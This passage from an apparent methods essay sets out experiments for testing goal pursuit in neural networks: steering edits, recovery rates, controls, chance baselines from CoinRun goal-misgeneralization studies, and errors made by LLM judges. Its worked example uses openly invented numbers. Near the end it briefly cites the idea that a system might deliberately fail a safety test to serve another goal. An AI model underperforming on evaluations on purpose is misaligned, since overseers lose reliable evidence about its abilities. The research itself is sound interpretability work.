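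Recovery may be possible only within a narrow range of intervention strengths. In the strength test by McKenzie and colleagues, restarts were most successful at a weaker setting than the one where they were most common. At that weaker setting, 83% of restarts improved the answer, though that figure comes from at most about six restarts. The experimenter should plot derailment, coherence and recovery separately against strength, and look for recovery at strengths that derail the network but leave it coherent.

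Two controls are easy to add. The first is a sham intervention, which runs the same software with the steering strength set to zero and can rule out the explanation that the experimental setup itself changed the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also uses it to detect any drift between the software that produced the original answers and the software used for steering. The second control is a push in a random direction, of the same size as the real steering. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matches the size at every position. This control tests whether the effect depends on the direction of the edit or whether any push of that size would have the same effect.

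A good controller should also recover from random pushes, so equal recovery from random pushes and the real edit isn't evidence against goal pursuit. Many random pushes barely affect the network's behaviour, so a fair comparison also needs some that disrupt it about as often as the real edit does.

### Luck and the visible situation

A chance baseline is fair only if the comparison system moves in much the same way as the network. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version of the video game CoinRun, where it learned to run past obstacles to a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still hit the coin sometimes, so they calculated how often an agent would do so if the coin were invisible.

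Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give figures for a similar agent in *CoinRun*. It collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right. The corrected score is 0.0363/0.445, or about 0.08, and even that may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, trained further with a reward for reaching the coin, collected it in 71.70% of levels, a score of 0.36.

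The next step is to replay the visible situation without the intervention. For a language model, this means giving the off-topic text to an unsteered copy, as in the prefix experiments. For a maze agent, it means placing a fresh copy, with no memory of the edit, on the square where the edited agent ended up. If the copy reaches the goal just as often, the visible state of the maze is enough to explain the recovery, and we need not suppose that the network detected the edit internally. The agent may still be using feedback from the environment to correct its course, as a torpedo does.

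### Moving the target and disabling its representation

Moving the target tests whether the experimenter has identified it correctly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour mattered more to its choice than shape. Training also affects what an agent treats as its target. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level would later go to it wherever it was placed.

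In a persistence experiment, the experimenter should move the target after the edit has taken effect. If the network then pursues the new target, that rules out the explanation that it is repeating a fixed route or heading for a fixed place. With a language model, the experimenter could replace the question in the prompt once the answer has gone off topic, and see which question the model returns to.

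Finally, the experimenter disables the supposed error signal or goal representation during recovery. If the network recovers just as well, the recovery doesn't depend on that component, though a second copy of the information could be replacing it. If recovery stops, the experimenter has to rule out general damage, for example by removing random components of similar importance instead, or by measuring performance before recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues removed 26 features associated with restarts, the average first-attempt score only moved from 26.3 to 27.4, so the removal probably didn't make the model much worse at answering in general.

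### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two agents, A and B, have learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze with several routes. During the first few moves, the experimenter edits each agent's activations so that it enters the wrong corridor. She then stops editing. Each condition has 200 runs. In the last two rows, she moves the cheese to the bottom right corner after the edit. Both corners are equally easy to reach by chance.

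| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, or a sham edit | 95% | 95% |
| Agent that can't detect the cheese, from the same wrong corridor | 20% | 20% |
| Edit | 60% | 60% |
| Fresh copy in the same wrong corridor | 62% | 61% |
| Edit, with random components disabled | 58% | 59% |
| Edit, with the supposed goal representation disabled | 25% | 25% |
| Edit, cheese moved: arrives at the cheese | 58% | 20% |
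| Edit, cheese moved: arrives at the old corner | 21% | 60% |

After the edit, both agents have a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.5, about halfway between chance and perfect recovery. Disabling the supposed goal representation lowers the score to 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06. The difference between the 25% recovery rate and the 20% expected by chance has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the remaining recovery could easily be luck. Disabling random components has almost no effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

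The fresh copies do as well as the edited agents, so the edited agents recover by responding to the board. The experimenter has no evidence that either agent noticed the edit.

Until she moves the cheese, the two agents are indistinguishable, and both appear to pursue cheese. When she moves it, agent A follows it, with a score of 0.48, while agent B scores 0 for the cheese and 0.5 for the old corner. The representation she disabled in agent B was of the corner, and it had looked like a representation of the cheese only because the cheese was always there.

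Agent B may still have a goal. If it reaches the corner by new routes from other starting points, the corner is its target, and by the cybernetic criterion it pursues the corner as well as agent A pursues cheese. It has only a habit if it repeats the same turns wherever it starts.

The example doesn't yet isolate an error signal in agent A, because the agent would probably do badly without a representation of the cheese even in runs with no edit. Disabling a signal specific to correcting mistakes should leave arrivals near 95% in ordinary runs and lower them only after a wrong turn.

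### Which criteria these tests can reach

Even a complete set of results like agent A's bears on only some accounts of what a goal is.

| Criterion | Most useful test | What an internal intervention can do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | compare arrivals after the edit with chance | support or count against it |
| Plasticity | edit the agent off several routes, from several starting points | support or count against it |
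| Control by error | disable or falsify the error signal | support or count against it |
| Represented outcome | change the represented target and see where the agent goes | support or count against it |
| Capacity for mistakes | trigger a needless correction | support it, if something else settles what counts as a mistake |
| Goal as the best prediction | check whether the goal still predicts behaviour after the edit | only refute a proposed goal |
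| Guidance by a field | block information from the board after the edit | only refute it, if recovery continues |
| Adapting when actions have different effects | swap the effects of "left" and "right" | nothing, unless the effects change as well |
| Value to a beneficiary | none inside the network | nothing |
| History of success | examine or repeat the training | nothing |

An edit can refute a proposed goal by showing that the goal no longer predicts what the network does. If the goal still predicts the network's behaviour, that is weaker evidence, because another goal may predict it too. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and they needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

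An edit also can't establish that a field guides the network, because McShea's fields lie outside the network and confirming that one exists requires studying the surroundings. An edit can reveal even less about value and history, since neither depends on how the network responds to it.

### Judges that misread recovery

Recovery in language models is rare enough that a judge's small errors matter. Suppose 40 of 1,000 steered answers really recover, and the judge correctly labels 32 of them as recoveries but also mislabels 3% of the other 960, or about 29. The measured recovery rate would be 6.1%, and nearly half of the counted recoveries would be false.

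Comparing two conditions helps only if the judge makes the same errors in both. If disabling a component makes the text look stranger and the judge now wrongly accepts only 1%, the reported recovery rate falls by about a third, to 4.2%, even though actual recovery hasn't changed.

Unscored answers can cause bias in the other direction. Bas and Novak left out answers that their judge, GPT-4.1, refused to score or couldn't score clearly. If most of those are gibberish, leaving out such answers in a recovery experiment would remove failures and inflate the success rate. They also warn that the judge may score exaggerated versions of a behaviour higher than subtle ones. A judge of recovery could similarly score an effusive apology higher than a return to the question without comment. It would help to hide the experimental condition from the judge, count unscorable answers as failures in at least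 one version of the analysis, and have people check a random sample from every condition.

### When the network doesn't recover

A torpedo with a jammed rudder misses its ship, though its guidance system may still be working. Similarly, a network can fail to recover because the edit damaged its ability to act, changed its target, or left it too little time. Arghal and colleagues argue more generally that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and that a system could even fail a safety test because failing serves some other goal.

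Where the network ends up can help tell the explanations apart. Langosco and colleagues call it a capability failure when their agent dies or gets stuck, and a goal failure when it skilfully reaches the wrong place. After an edit, an agent that bumps into walls is probably damaged, while one that goes efficiently to another corner probably has a new target. The experimenter can also give the edited agent an easier task that needs the same skills, such as reaching cheese at the end of the corridor it is already in. If it can't do that either, its failure to return to the old target doesn't show whether it had one.
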